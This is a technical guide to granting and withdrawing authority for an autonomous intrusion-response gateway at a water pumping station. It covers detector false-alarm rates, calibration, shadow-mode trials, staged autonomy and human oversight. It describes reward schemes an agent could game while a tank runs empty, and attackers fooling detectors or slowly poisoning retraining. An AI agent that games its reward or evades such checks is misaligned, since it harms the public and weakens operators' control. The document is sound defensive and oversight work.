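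If nobody answers, the gateway should keep holding the file. The original is still on the logging computer, so the contractor can ask again in the morning. The gateway should not release the file automatically after a set time, because an attacker could then start the upload on a Friday evening and wait. The section "When the device is wrong, broken or attacked" covers what should happen to outgoing data if the gateway fails.

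## Setting indicators for trust in an automated decision

Under the cost rule, the gateway may block an outside address if the probability of a real attack is above 3.8%, and cut the remote link if it is above 80%. The gateway therefore needs a reliable estimate of that probability. A detector's advertised accuracy is not that probability, and neither is the confidence score it may attach to each alarm. The utility therefore has to choose *trust indicators*, which are measured quantities that must reach a set value before an automated decision may take effect.

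### Accuracy, false alarms and the base rate

Suppose one of the gateway's 100,000 daily events is a real attack. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right about the other 99,999, so it would be 99.999% accurate while missing every attack.

It is more useful to count attacks and harmless events separately. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate intrusion detection in industrial systems, lists the standard measures. For a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events, they come out as follows:

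| Measure | Calculation | At the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions / all events | 99.9% |
| Detection rate | Attacks that raise an alarm / all attacks | 99% |
| False-alarm rate | Harmless events that raise an alarm / all harmless events | 0.1% |
| Precision | Alarms that are real attacks / all alarms | About 1% |

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% doesn't mean that 0.1% of the alarms are false. It means that 0.1% of harmless events set off an alarm, and there are so many harmless events that about 99% of the alarms are false. With base rate *r*, detection rate *D* and false-alarm rate *F*,

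precision = rD / (rD + (1 − r)F)

The gateway raises 0.99 real alarms a day and about 100 false ones, so only 0.98% of its alarms are real. This is below both thresholds, so the gateway shouldn't even block an address in response to a typical alarm. Each wrong block costs 200, so the utility would spend 20,000 a day to prevent a loss of about 5,000.

The formula also gives the maximum false-alarm rate for each action. To reach 3.8% precision, the detector may raise at most about 25 false alarms a day, or one in 4,000 harmless events. To reach 80%, it may raise at most one every four days, or one in 400,000. A false-alarm rate of one in a million means one false alarm every ten days and a precision of 91%, which is enough for both actions.

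Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, contrary to previous belief, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. His later journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, warned that the necessary rate may sometimes be too low to achieve. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around one in 100, with rare exceptions at one in 1,000. At one in 100, the gateway would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day.

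*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for attackers who misuse a computer's own tools. In a trial, the detector produced far more false alarms than expected. The paper concludes that it is better to have analysts sift through false alarms than to miss real attacks. That is reasonable for alerts, but when a device acts on its alarms, each false alarm becomes a false block. The gateway may need a sensitive setting for alerts and a much stricter one for actions.

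The base rate is a guess. If the station is attacked once a month instead of once a day, the one-in-a-million detector has a precision of 25% and is no longer allowed to cut the link. The utility also has to count attacks consistently, because a single intrusion can produce hundreds of suspicious events, and counting each one as a separate attack would make the precision look much better than it is.

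### What a confidence score is worth

Precision is an average over all alarms, and some alarms have much stronger evidence than others. A confidence score could separate them if it were *calibrated*, meaning it matches how often the detector is right. Of 1,000 alarms with a score of 80%, about 800 should be real attacks. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that a neural network's output has the mathematical form of a probability but is often overconfident.

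The usual test is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts decisions into bins by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (decisions in bin / all decisions) × |accuracy − confidence|

This average can look almost perfect even when a detector misses every attack. If the detector that never raises an alarm gives every event a 100% probability of being harmless, its calibration error is only 0.001%. *Toward Autonomous and Efficient Cybersecurity* (2025) compared several intrusion detectors, whose calibration errors ranged from 1.98% down to roughly 0.02% for the system it proposed. Even 0.02% is 20 times the gateway's base rate, so an error of that size could be much larger than the probability the gateway is trying to estimate.

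In *Too Sure to Be Safe*, Li, Wang and Lu (2026) tested detectors that search computer logs for anomalies and measured the average confidence of the wrong answers alone. In one comparison, accuracy was above 99.9% and the calibration error was tiny, but the average confidence of the wrong answers was about 90% for the smallest model and nearly 99% for the largest. Anomalies that the detectors classified as normal often had confidence scores above 90%, while false alarms had much lower scores. A utility should therefore be wary of letting a confident "harmless" from one detector cancel an alarm from another. Giving rare anomalies more weight in training helped, reducing the average confidence of wrong answers from 99.6% to 71.8% in one test.

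Scores also depend on how common attacks were in the training data. Suppose half the events in a detector's training data were attacks, and its scores are perfectly calibrated on that data. A score of 99.9% then means odds of 999 to 1 in favour of an attack. At the gateway, harmless events outnumber attacks by 99,999 to 1, so the odds become 999 to 99,999, or a probability of about 1%. The original score would have to be 99.99975% for the probability of an attack at the gateway to be 80%. The utility can make this correction itself, but only if attacks and harmless traffic at the station look like those in the training data.

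### Guaranteed error rates

*Conformal prediction* replaces the score with a guarantee. It works with any detector that can rate how well each possible label fits an event:

1. The operator takes labelled traffic that the detector has not trained on and measures how badly the correct label fits each event.
2. The operator finds the value that 95% of these measurements don't exceed.
3. For each new event, the detector returns every label whose misfit is no greater than that value.

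The returned set then contains the correct label at least 95% of the time if new traffic resembles the traffic from the first step. Attackers have a strong incentive to make their traffic different, so this condition may not hold.

Zhenpeng Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, randomly altered features that an attacker can control, such as packet counts and durations, and measured the effect on a fine-tuned language model with five possible labels. On one public dataset, the promised 95% coverage fell to 39% with smaller changes and 36% with larger ones. On another, it fell only to about 84%.

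Repeating the first two steps with similarly altered traffic brought the figure back to about 95%. But on the dataset with the worst losses, the detector achieved this by returning more than four of the five labels on average, which gives an operator almost no information. Li sends every case without exactly one label to a person, so the guarantee holds mostly because the detector leaves the decision to someone else. An attacker who could query the model and adapt to its scores still reduced coverage by up to 19 percentage points. When the detector used only features the attacker can't influence, none of 180 attack attempts changed its input, but its accuracy on ordinary traffic fell by 7 to 14 percentage points.

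An overall guarantee of 95% is also much too weak for the gateway. It allows 5,000 wrong sets a day, and the day's one attack could be among them every time. In Li's tests, coverage for some rare kinds of attack was as low as 48% while overall coverage was close to 95%. Setting a separate limit for each label raised the lowest coverage on that dataset to 98%.

With separate limits, the utility could in principle guarantee a false-alarm rate of one in a million. The method needs at least 999,999 harmless events, which the gateway collects in ten days. Someone would have to establish that none of them was an attack and that those ten days were typical. The guarantee also wouldn't cover how many attacks the detector still catches at such a strict setting. "Testing the device before and after it is given authority" covers how much testing a low error rate requires.

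### Agreement between detectors

Two mediocre detectors can together perform as well as a very good one. If each has a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and their mistakes are independent, both will flag 98% of attacks but only one in a million harmless events. If one event in 100,000 is an attack, the precision of a joint alarm is 91%.

It is difficult to make two detectors independent, because the same event, such as a software update at the station, might look suspicious to both. If the second detector repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms, there are ten joint false alarms a day and the precision drops to 9%. That is still high enough to justify blocking an address, but far too low to justify cutting the link. Detectors are more likely to be independent if they use different data, for example if one examines network traffic and the other checks whether the pumps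 are behaving as ordered. However, if both detectors must agree before the device acts, an attacker can stay hidden by fooling only one of them.

The gateway could also wait for further alarms from the same detector. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposed such "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Repeated alarms from one detector are weaker evidence than alarms from two separate detectors, because if a contractor's unusual laptop triggers a detector once, it will probably trigger it again.

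Some systems measure agreement within a single detector. *Semantic Multi-Agent Intrusion Detection for IoT* (2026) based confidence on whether the stages of the detector's reasoning agreed. Average confidence was 0.91 for correct answers and 0.73 for wrong ones. The difference is useful for deciding which cases a person should check first. But 0.73 is high for a wrong answer, and stages that work from the same data can agree on the same mistake.

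### Disagreement as a sign of uncertainty

C-MADF, short for Causal Multi-Agent Decision Framework, deliberately sets two agents against each other. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a "Blue" agent that earns rewards in training for stopping attacks and a "Red" agent that earns them for preventing unjustified disruption. Red is a sceptic here and doesn't play the attacker. A decision goes like this:

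1. The system uses past records to estimate which events cause which, and builds a map of the steps an investigation may take. The map doesn't allow a jump from the first alert straight to "threat mitigated".
2. Both agents rate the actions that the map allows at this point.
3. The system calculates how far their ratings differ.
4. If the difference is too large, the system stops and refers the case to a person. It does the same if a second score, which combines the clarity of the explanation, the amount of similar past experience and the confidence in the action, is too low.

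One of the measures the paper suggests for the difference is total variation, which is half the sum of the gaps between the two sets of ratings. Suppose Blue gives 70% to isolating a pump controller, 20% to gathering more evidence and 10% to doing nothing, while Red gives 20%, 60% and 20%. The difference is

½ × (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 0.5

on a scale from 0 to 1. If the utility has set the limit at 0.3, the gateway asks an operator.

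Zhang and colleagues tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of laboratory traffic from internet-connected devices. They compared it with three recent detectors, using the same data for all of them, and also removed parts of C-MADF to see what each contributed. The results are averages over three runs:

| System | Precision | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-MADF | 99.7% | 96.1% | 1.8% |
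| Best of the three other detectors | 98.5% | 94.1% | 8.4% |
| C-MADF without the causal model | 90.3% | 95.9% | 59.4% |
| C-MADF without Red | 96.3% | 96.3% | 21.2% |
| C-MADF without Blue | 95.7% | 97.2% | 25.1% |

The precision of 99.7% is possible only because attacks were so common in the test, where the published figures imply they made up about 85% of cases. At the gateway's base rate of attacks, the same system would raise about 1,800 false alarms a day, and its precision would be about 0.05%.

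The comparison between versions is more encouraging, since both agents together raised far fewer false alarms than either alone. The reason is less clear, because the sceptical agent alone raised more false alarms than the threat-seeking one alone, the opposite of what their training should produce. The results support having two agents, but they don't show that Red makes the system more cautious.

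Zhang and colleagues also say little about disagreement as an indicator. They report that the second score was high when the agents agreed and the evidence was strong, but agreement is an input to that score, so this result partly follows from how the score is calculated. They don't report how often the agents disagreed, or how often the agents agreed on a wrong action. The utility would need both figures to set its limit.

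The two agents also share inputs and a network design, so a falsified tank reading could mislead both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that shared blind spots could defeat the method and suggest using a different kind of model for each agent. Agreement between the agents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two detectors with separate sensors.

### Distance from familiar conditions

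A detector's past performance is a poor guide to how it will handle conditions it has never encountered. *FIRCE*, a system by Barrett, Li and colleagues (2026), checks for unfamiliar conditions by comparing each decision with earlier ones. It calculates the share of past events with the same label that fitted the label as badly as the new event or worse. If only three in 1,000 did, the event is unusual, and the system rejects the decision as unreliable. When recent traffic shows signs of change, the system retrains the detector and resets its limits.

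Barrett and colleagues tested it on traffic from ten commercial devices, with new attacks in the later recordings, and reported near-perfect precision and detection. Most of the attacks were floods of traffic, which are fairly easy to distinguish from normal use. Barrett and colleagues list data theft and attackers moving between machines among the cases that still need testing.

Familiarity is an unreliable indicator of safety. A burst water main during a heatwave would produce readings the gateway has never received before, and isolating a pump would make things worse. A thief with the contractor's password, meanwhile, can log in at the contractor's usual time. If the gateway is retrained on recent traffic, an attacker who changes the traffic slowly enough could get the system to treat the attack as normal. To guard against this, the utility could keep an older, fixed set of records and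 have the gateway compare new traffic with that as well.

### Fresh data and unaltered software

A correct reading can still be too old to use. The tank in the earlier example loses 100 cubic metres of water an hour with the valve open. If the gateway can tolerate an error of 20 cubic metres, a level reading is usable for 12 minutes. Pipe pressure can change within seconds, so the utility should set an age limit for each kind of reading instead of one for all data.

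A recent timestamp doesn't prove that a reading is recent. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' model can delay readings or replay old ones, and the sensor's clock may be wrong. The gateway can send the sensor a random number and require the signed reply to include it, so an old reply won't match. This doesn't help if someone has tampered with the sensor, because a compromised sensor can send fresh but false readings.

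The gateway's own software needs a check too. At start-up, a protected chip can calculate a fingerprint of each program and sign it, and the control centre can compare it with the approved fingerprint. A match shows that the right program started, but not that the program is free of flaws, that its settings are right or that nobody has taken control of it since. A legitimate update also changes the fingerprint, so a healthy gateway fails the check if the utility hasn't registered the new one.

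Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can't alter the defending software. De Lucia and colleagues try to make this assumption more likely to hold by keeping the agent outside the operating system it protects, where malware can't easily disable it or feed it false information. This is a reason to run the pumping station's gateway detector on separate hardware from the logging computer.

### Evidence from other devices

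If gateways at several other stations report attacks, this station is more likely to be a target too. If its expected attack rate rises tenfold, to ten in 100,000 events, the ordinary detector's precision rises from 1% to 9%, which is high enough to justify blocking an outside address.

An attacker who controls one neighbouring gateway can send false warnings and cause false blocks at all the others. De Lucia and colleagues propose that devices sign and date their messages and meet set conditions before they join the network. These checks establish who sent a warning and when, but a hijacked gateway may still have valid keys.

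A reputation score can add a record of how often each neighbour's past warnings were right. The score reacts slowly, because a gateway with two years of accurate warnings keeps its good reputation on the day an attacker takes it over. Counting votes can mislead too, because three neighbours may be repeating one gateway's mistake. Warnings should therefore include their original source, and each source should count only once.

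The utility can limit the damage by restricting how the gateway acts on outside evidence. A neighbour's warning could lead to closer monitoring or a brief block on an address, but the gateway should need evidence of its own before it isolates a pump or cuts the link. A message that all is well should never cancel a local alarm. If a message fails its signature check, the gateway should ignore it and tell the operators.

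### From indicators to a rule

Averaging all the indicators into one trust score can hide a serious failure. If three indicators count equally and score 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4, the average is 0.8, and a system that requires 0.75 to act would do so despite the 0.4. C-MADF partly avoids this by setting a separate limit for disagreement. For the gateway, it is safer to set a minimum for every indicator that an action requires.

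The probability threshold comes from the cost rule. The other conditions depend on what could make that probability wrong, and they should be stricter for actions that do more harm.

| Action | Probability of an attack | Other conditions | If an indicator is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record in more detail, raise an alert | No minimum | None | Do it anyway, and report what is missing |
| Block one outside address | Above 3.8% | The gateway has passed its software check | Apply only the fixed firewall rules |
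| Isolate one pump controller during an outage | Above 80% | Two detectors with separate data agree, the tank reading is under 12 minutes old, and the software check is valid | Leave it connected, but refuse changes to its settings |
| Cut the remote link | Above 80% | The same two detectors agree, the software check is valid, and the link can reconnect without a site visit | Ask a person, and keep the link up until someone answers |

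The probability in the second column has to come from the record of similar alarms at this station or from realistic tests, with a correction for the base rate. If there are too few similar alarms to estimate it, the gateway should treat the probability as missing rather than use the detector's raw confidence score.

The gateway should treat a missing indicator as failed. If it used the last known value, an attacker could wait for a good value and then cut off the source. But if a missing indicator stopped every response, an attacker could disarm the gateway by jamming one sensor. The last column therefore gives, for each case, a milder action that the utility has approved in advance. A missing indicator should never lead to a stronger action than the gateway would have taken if every indicator were present.

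Suppose both detectors flag a pump controller at two in the morning while the link is down. The estimated probability is 91% and the software check is valid, but the latest tank reading is 20 minutes old. The gateway leaves the controller running, refuses any changes to its settings and requests a new reading. If the new reading shows a full tank, the gateway can isolate the controller for half an hour, as long as the other pump is working. If no reading arrives, the pump keeps running because the gateway can't rule out an empty tank.

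## Testing the device before and after it is given authority

The probabilities in the gateway's rules have to come from a record of its past decisions, and a newly installed gateway has no record. The utility has to build that record without putting the water supply at risk. It can do this in stages, widening the gateway's authority only when the evidence supports it.

| Stage | What the gateway does | What the utility can learn | What it still can't know |
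|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Defends a model of the station | How the gateway handles attacks too dangerous to stage for real | How it handles real traffic, people and faults |
| Shadow mode | Records what it would have done on live traffic, but does nothing | How often it would have stopped something legitimate | What its actions would have led to |
| A few reversible actions | Blocks single outside addresses, isolates the spare sensor | Whether actions work, have side effects and end on time | How it performs with more harmful actions |
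| Wider authority | Acts within the whole operating envelope | How it performs over months, against attackers who react | How it will handle conditions that haven't occurred yet |
| Withdrawal | Asks first, or returns to shadow mode | Why its performance fell | Whether the next fault will look similar |

### How defensive agents train

A gateway with fixed rules needs no training, but one that chooses among responses has to learn which to prefer. The leading method in research is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Errors on a live network are expensive, so training usually takes place in a simulated network called a gym:

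1. The simulator gives the agent an observation, such as a list of computers that have raised alerts.
2. The agent picks an action, such as isolating one of them.
3. The simulator works out what the attacker and the ordinary users do next, and how this changes the network.
4. The agent receives a reward or a penalty.
5. The training program adjusts the agent so that it chooses well-rewarded actions more often.

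*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from a workshop of 25 experts. One example scoring scheme in the paper takes off 2 points when an attacker compromises a computer and 1 point when the agent restores one, and adds 0.1 when the agent leaves things alone. The agent loses the same 1 point for restoring a pump controller as for restoring an office laptop, and loses nothing if a tank runs empty, so it could get an excellent score while the town has no water. Hicks and colleagues therefore recommend examining which machines the attacker reached and where the agent intervened, as well as the average score.

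Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use when they wrote *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a joint roadmap from the Alan Turing Institute and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In one public competition they describe, the second CAGE challenge, the simulated network had 13 computers and 158 possible defensive actions, of which the winning agent considered only 36. A real network has far more possible actions. Even ten computers with ten programs each and ten settings per program give 1,000 settings to change.

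The roadmap's requirements included *transferability*, meaning that an agent must work in a network that doesn't exactly match the one it trained in. The roadmap also called for policy guidance on how capable and trustworthy an agent must be, given the risk of its decisions, before anyone authorises it.

### From simulated to real networks

Researchers have since tested transfer on more realistic networks, but mostly *emulated* ones, which run real software on virtual machines. The attackers and users are usually still automated, and no essential service, such as a water supply, depends on the network.

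*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites an early result in which agents trained in the CybORG simulator had a success rate of only 66% when moved to its matching emulator.

The most informative recent test used a larger network, of 37 virtual machines. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) trained agents in simulation and then ran them on this network. In each run, an automated attacker had two hours to break in. A "guided" attacker headed for one particular server, while an "exploratory" one roamed more widely. The agents could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network. The score added the harm from the attack to the disruption from the defence, so lower is better.

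| Defender | Guided attacker, no users | Guided attacker, with users | Exploratory attacker, with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule: act on every alert | 4,721 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained on perfect alerts | 6,307 | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with some wrong alerts | 3,214 | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | Not tested | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Simulated users set off false alerts by sending email and opening files. Against the guided attacker, these alerts raised the three automated defenders' costs by 80% to 109%, and all three did worse than doing nothing. Against the exploratory attacker, the agent trained with wrong alerts did better than doing nothing, but people did better still. Only five people took part, so their exact scores don't mean much, but their lead over the agents was large.

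Nyberg and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can outperform a fixed rule, as their agent trained with wrong alerts did. Their other agent did worse than the fixed rule in every condition, so realistic errors in training seem to matter more than the learning method. Even the better agent was trained with a false-alert rate of only 1% for each type of attack step, while the emulated network with users produced 3.3%. The training software, described in *The MAL Simulator* (2026), treats each false alert as a separate random event. On a real network, false alerts probably come in bunches, for example when an administrator logs in to several machines in a row.

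The appendix on what went wrong is just as useful to a utility. For several rounds the attacking software was faulty, and the researchers credited their agents with stopping the attacks. They noticed the mistake only when they compared the agents with a defender that did nothing. After that, they began each day with an undefended run to check that the attacks worked. A technical fault also kept one type of alert from ever reaching the agents. A utility can catch both problems by running the same attacks with the gateway switched off and by triggering every type of alert once.

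Hicks and colleagues relay one report, from a British defence research programme, that a transfer to a real system had some success but took a great deal of engineering.

Another approach is to train without a simulator. Du and Kiekintveld trained a defender for three days on an emulated network of eight machines, and it lost about half as many points as two standard methods. They call this an "operational network", but say they don't mean one with real users and attackers. Training the gateway on the live pumping station would be unacceptable, because it would have to isolate pumps to learn what happens.

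A copy of the station is a better place for such experiments. *COHORT* (2026) describes a system that replays a known attack on a copy of the network and rejects any proposed defence that breaks legitimate connections. The system needs an accurate copy, and producing one automatically is an unsolved problem. Engineers could plausibly build one by hand for a station with two pump controllers and a logging computer. The utility could then test what happens if the gateway isolates both pumps, which nobody should try on the real station.

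Simulation is a good way to find gateways that should be rejected. Passing is weak evidence that a gateway is ready to act on its own, because the simulator contains only the users, faults and attackers that someone thought to include.

### Shadow mode and earned autonomy

The security company NullRabbit has built a proposal around shadow mode, which it calls *earned autonomy*. A device gets authority only after it has shown on the site's own traffic that its decisions are good. Morley (2026), in *On Earned Autonomy*, sets out seven parts:

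- bounded scope: each kind of attack needs its own grant of authority
- rehearsal on reality: the device first runs in shadow mode on live traffic
- counterfactual record: it logs what it would have done, why, and what the result would have been
- human review: people check a varied sample of these decisions
- explicit threshold: the device may not act until it meets a set standard, without exceptions
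- continuous validation: the checks go on afterwards, and authority ends automatically if performance drops
- reversibility and audit: the device logs and explains every action, and people can correct mistakes

NullRabbit's design divides the work between two programs: IBSR, which evaluates traffic but can't block it, and Guard, which blocks traffic but doesn't evaluate it. IBSR can therefore run for as long as the operator likes before Guard is given permission to act. Morley also wants different people to build the system, operate it and grant its authority, because a builder who sets the threshold has a conflict of interest. For the utility, this means the vendor shouldn't decide when the gateway has passed its tests.

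An undated NullRabbit blog post, also called *On Earned Autonomy*, describes one test in which a single source sent a web server more than 2,400 connection requests a second, a common way to overload a server. IBSR calculated that blocking would have removed 89% of the attack traffic, but it rated this kind of attack as unsafe for automatic blocking because its upper bound on false blocks was 100%, against a limit of 5%. A bound of 100% means the evidence couldn't rule out that every block would have been wrong.

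This is a vendor's unverified account of its own product. The post doesn't state how long the test ran, how much legitimate traffic there was, how the bound was calculated or what the 5% is a share of. If it is a share of legitimate events, the gateway could make 5,000 false blocks a day and still pass. If it is a share of all blocks, it is stricter than the 80% probability that the gateway needs to cut its link. The test does illustrate the sound principle that stopping an attack isn't enough to justify authority. But a program that never approved anything would also have refused, so one refusal is little evidence of how well the threshold works.

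*On Earned Autonomy*, published in January 2026, doesn't include this test. Its entry on the research repository Zenodo lists the software's development status as "Concept". The paper's main example is a hypothetical account of how the system might have stopped Heartbleed, a flaw that leaked data from web servers in 2014. Morley calls the example "illustrative, not empirical".

The example applies the operator's 90% threshold to the wrong figure. In the imagined trial, IBSR flags 23 unusual events, of which 19, or 83%, are malicious. Guard then blocks the attack because IBSR's confidence is 91.3%, although its record falls short of the threshold. A utility that adopts earned autonomy should apply the threshold to the record.

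### How many clean events are enough

The earlier target for the gateway's false-alarm rate was one in a million. A simple rule determines how long a trial must run to support such a figure.

Suppose the true false-alarm rate is *p* and the gateway handles *n* independent harmless events. The probability that it raises no false alarm at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a device makes no errors in *n* independent test cases, its error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A device with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing the trial without an error.

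For one in a million, *n* has to be three million. At 100,000 events a day, this takes 30 days.

A gateway that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of passing this trial, because it would raise three false alarms on average. One with a true rate of one in ten million would pass about 74% of the time. The utility can run a longer trial that permits one or two false alarms. With one, the limit is about 4.7/*n*, so the trial would need to last 47 days. With two, it is 6.3/*n*, which requires 63 days. The utility should choose the length and the permitted number of false alarms beforehand, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps extending the trial until the result looks good. If the vendor adjusts the detector after a false alarm, the count starts again from zero.

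The rule also assumes that the events are independent, and most of the gateway's events are not. If the pump controller sends nearly the same reading every few seconds, a thousand of these readings are hardly better evidence than one. If each distinct situation at the station produces 1,000 similar events, three million events cover only 3,000 situations, and the limit is one in 1,000.

A clean month also doesn't show how many attacks the gateway missed, because an attack it misses in shadow mode may never appear in anyone's records at the station. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) scores agents by counting every compromise, which is possible in a simulator but not on a production network. The utility therefore has to stage attacks itself. If the gateway catches 30 out of 30, the result supports a miss rate below about 10%. To support 1%, it would have to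 catch 300 out of 300. The attacks need to differ, since 300 repeats of one attack mostly test the same thing.

The decision to cut the link needs fewer test cases, because it only has to be right at least 80% of the time. By the rule of three, about 15 correct proposals in a row would support an error rate of no more than 3/15, or 20%. If the station is attacked once a month, collecting 15 real cases takes more than a year. Staged attacks can't replace the missing cases, because the utility could raise the share of correct proposals by staging more attacks.

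### What a clean month leaves out

Once a year, say, technicians spend a day servicing both pumps. They connect unfamiliar laptops, restart the controllers and send commands that nobody sends at other times. A 30-day trial at a random time of year has only an 8% chance of including that day.

Suppose the day produces 500 unusual events and the gateway misjudges all of them. Out of 36.5 million events in the year, that is an error rate of nearly 14 in a million, about 14 times the target. This can happen even if the gateway made no errors in the trial. The average also doesn't show how bad the day would be, because all 500 errors would affect technicians who are trying to get the pumps running again.

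A longer trial in shadow mode is not a practical way to test how the gateway handles service days, because there is only one a year. Showing that the gateway mishandles fewer than 10% of them would take 30 service days, and so 30 years. The 3/*n* rule is valid only for conditions like those in the trial, so ordinary days can't be counted toward the 30.

The utility should stage rare events during shadow mode. It can bring the service day forward, disconnect the main link so that traffic moves to the backup, restart the station as if after a power cut, and have the contractor log in from a new laptop. One rehearsal of each will reveal a gateway that gets the whole event wrong, though it won't establish an error rate. Events that can't be rehearsed, such as a large fire during a heatwave, should stay outside the operating envelope.

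Attackers add a different problem because they can choose how to behave during the trial. Morley warns that if an intruder is already in the network when the trial begins, the gateway may learn his traffic as normal. An attacker can also stay quiet for the 30 days, or he might set off false alarms so that the utility never lets the gateway act.

Shadow mode doesn't show how attackers react to being blocked either. Du and Kiekintveld gave their defender two scripted opponents. One withdrew from a machine at the first sign of a decoy, and the other carried on if the target was valuable enough. A real attacker could use each block to learn the gateway's limits. In *Why Autonomous Enforcement Must Earn Authority*, Morley writes that NullRabbit keeps testing for ways around its own rules. The utility could hire testers to do the same, and give them several attempts with the blocks switched on.

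### The first real actions

Once the gateway starts to act, the utility can find faults in its actions that would not have appeared in shadow mode. Nyberg and colleagues, for example, had assumed that every action would succeed, but some never took effect because a message queue was full. An early version of their blocking action also stopped the blocked machine from sending alerts, so the agent could no longer detect anything on it. The simulated users, who were allowed to switch machines on, restarted the ones the agent had shut down.

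The pumping station can begin by letting the device block single outside addresses for one hour at a time, and then let it isolate the spare sensor, both on weekdays when someone is watching. After each action, staff should check that it took effect and ended on time, and that alarms still arrive. They also need to test rollback before the station allows more serious actions.

Blocking makes the gateway harder to evaluate, because staff can't see what a blocked connection would have done. Complaints help staff find mistaken blocks, but a customer or contractor may give up without complaining. Staff can investigate a random sample of blocked addresses each week to find out who was using them.

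Each extension of the gateway's authority needs its own evidence. Correctly blocking a thousand addresses doesn't show that the gateway can safely isolate a pump, because that depends on the state of the tank and the other pump, and on the work under way. Morley calls gradually extending authority because of past success "scope creep". The utility could try the first pump isolations with a full tank and a technician at the station. Authority to cut the link should come last, if it is granted at all.

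### When to withdraw authority

The utility should write down the conditions for withdrawing the gateway's authority before granting any. At a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the gateway raises about three false alarms in 30 days, though chance alone will sometimes produce five or six. Eight or more would occur in only about 1% of such periods, so eight is a reasonable limit. If the rate rises tenfold, to one false alarm a day, the gateway reaches the limit in about eight days.

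That is too slow for actions that do serious harm. After a single wrong pump isolation or link cut, the gateway should lose authority to take that action until someone has explained the mistake.

The gateway should lose its authority automatically and regain it only when a person decides it should. An attacker may cause false alarms to trigger this loss, so the fixed firewall rules have to stay in force and the operators need to know at once when it happens.

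Authority can also become unjustified without any mistake, because the evidence no longer describes the device or the site. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute makes this point about military systems, where permission should not carry over if the model version or the sensor data behind it has changed. For the gateway, these events should reopen the decision:

| Event | What to repeat |
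|---|---|
| Software update or retrained detector | Replay of recorded traffic, then shadow mode |
| New pump, controller or sensor | The ratings of all actions that affect it, then shadow mode and a rehearsed service day |
| New contractor or changed link | Shadow mode for the rules involved |
| Wider envelope or looser threshold | The full sequence of stages for the added authority |
| Too many false alarms, or one harmful mistake | Investigation, then the stage that should have revealed the fault |
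| Signs that an intruder was present during the trial | The whole trial, without the suspect records |
| Expiry date | Review by the person who renews the grant |

Updates are the hardest of these to handle. If every update required 30 days in shadow mode and the vendor released one each month, the gateway would never be allowed to act. Replaying the last 30 days of recorded traffic through the new version takes much less time and shows where the two versions' decisions differ. Staff can then concentrate on those differences, and a few days in shadow mode can reveal faults in the installation.

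A detector that keeps learning has a similar problem. Morley argues that defences must update continuously and keep re-earning their authority, but if a detector changes every day, no version of it has a 30-day record. The utility can avoid this by freezing the version that acts and letting a newer one learn in shadow mode until it passes the tests.

If an update repairs a serious security flaw in the gateway itself, the utility should install it immediately rather than leave the old version in control during testing. Until the new version passes its tests, the gateway should require approval for every action except sending alerts and applying its fixed firewall rules.

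## Keeping a person able to intervene

Several of the gateway's permissions depend on a person. An operator must approve isolating a pump controller, and someone must notice a bad block and lift it. These safeguards work only if that person is reachable, understands the situation and has enough time to act. The utility can test whether these conditions hold, just as it tests the gateway's decisions.

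### Approval, supervision and review

A person can approve each action before the device takes it, supervise the device and stop it if necessary, or review its actions afterwards.

| Form of oversight | What the person must see | What the person must know | What the person must be able to do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The proposed action, its likely effects and the evidence for it | What is happening at the site | Approve, refuse or choose something milder | Until waiting does serious harm |
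| Supervision | What the device is doing now | Which effects become permanent, and when | Stop the action and reverse it | Until the damage is permanent |
| Review | A full record, including events the device ignored | What really happened | Repair the effects, change the rules or withdraw authority | Until the mistake is likely to recur |

Kang and colleagues count a dashboard as oversight only if a qualified person can understand an action and override it in time. Their screen would show the possible actions, the equipment affected, whether the action is inside the operating envelope, how uncertain the device is, the action's consequences, and how to override it or roll it back. The pumping station's operators would also need to see how many hours of water are in the tank and who is working on site, because the gateway may have missed that information.

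The gateway's wording matters too. An experienced military engineer quoted in Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard's *Trust equals less death* (2024) said that many operators don't understand probabilities or graphs. Instead of "91%", the gateway could report that 10 of the last 11 similar alarms were real attacks.

Supervision is harder than approval in one respect, because nothing forces the supervisor to look. The gateway should therefore announce each action as it starts. Kang and colleagues also want at least two independent channels for stopping the device. If the gateway cuts the remote link, staff at the control centre can supervise that action only through a second connection that the gateway doesn't control.

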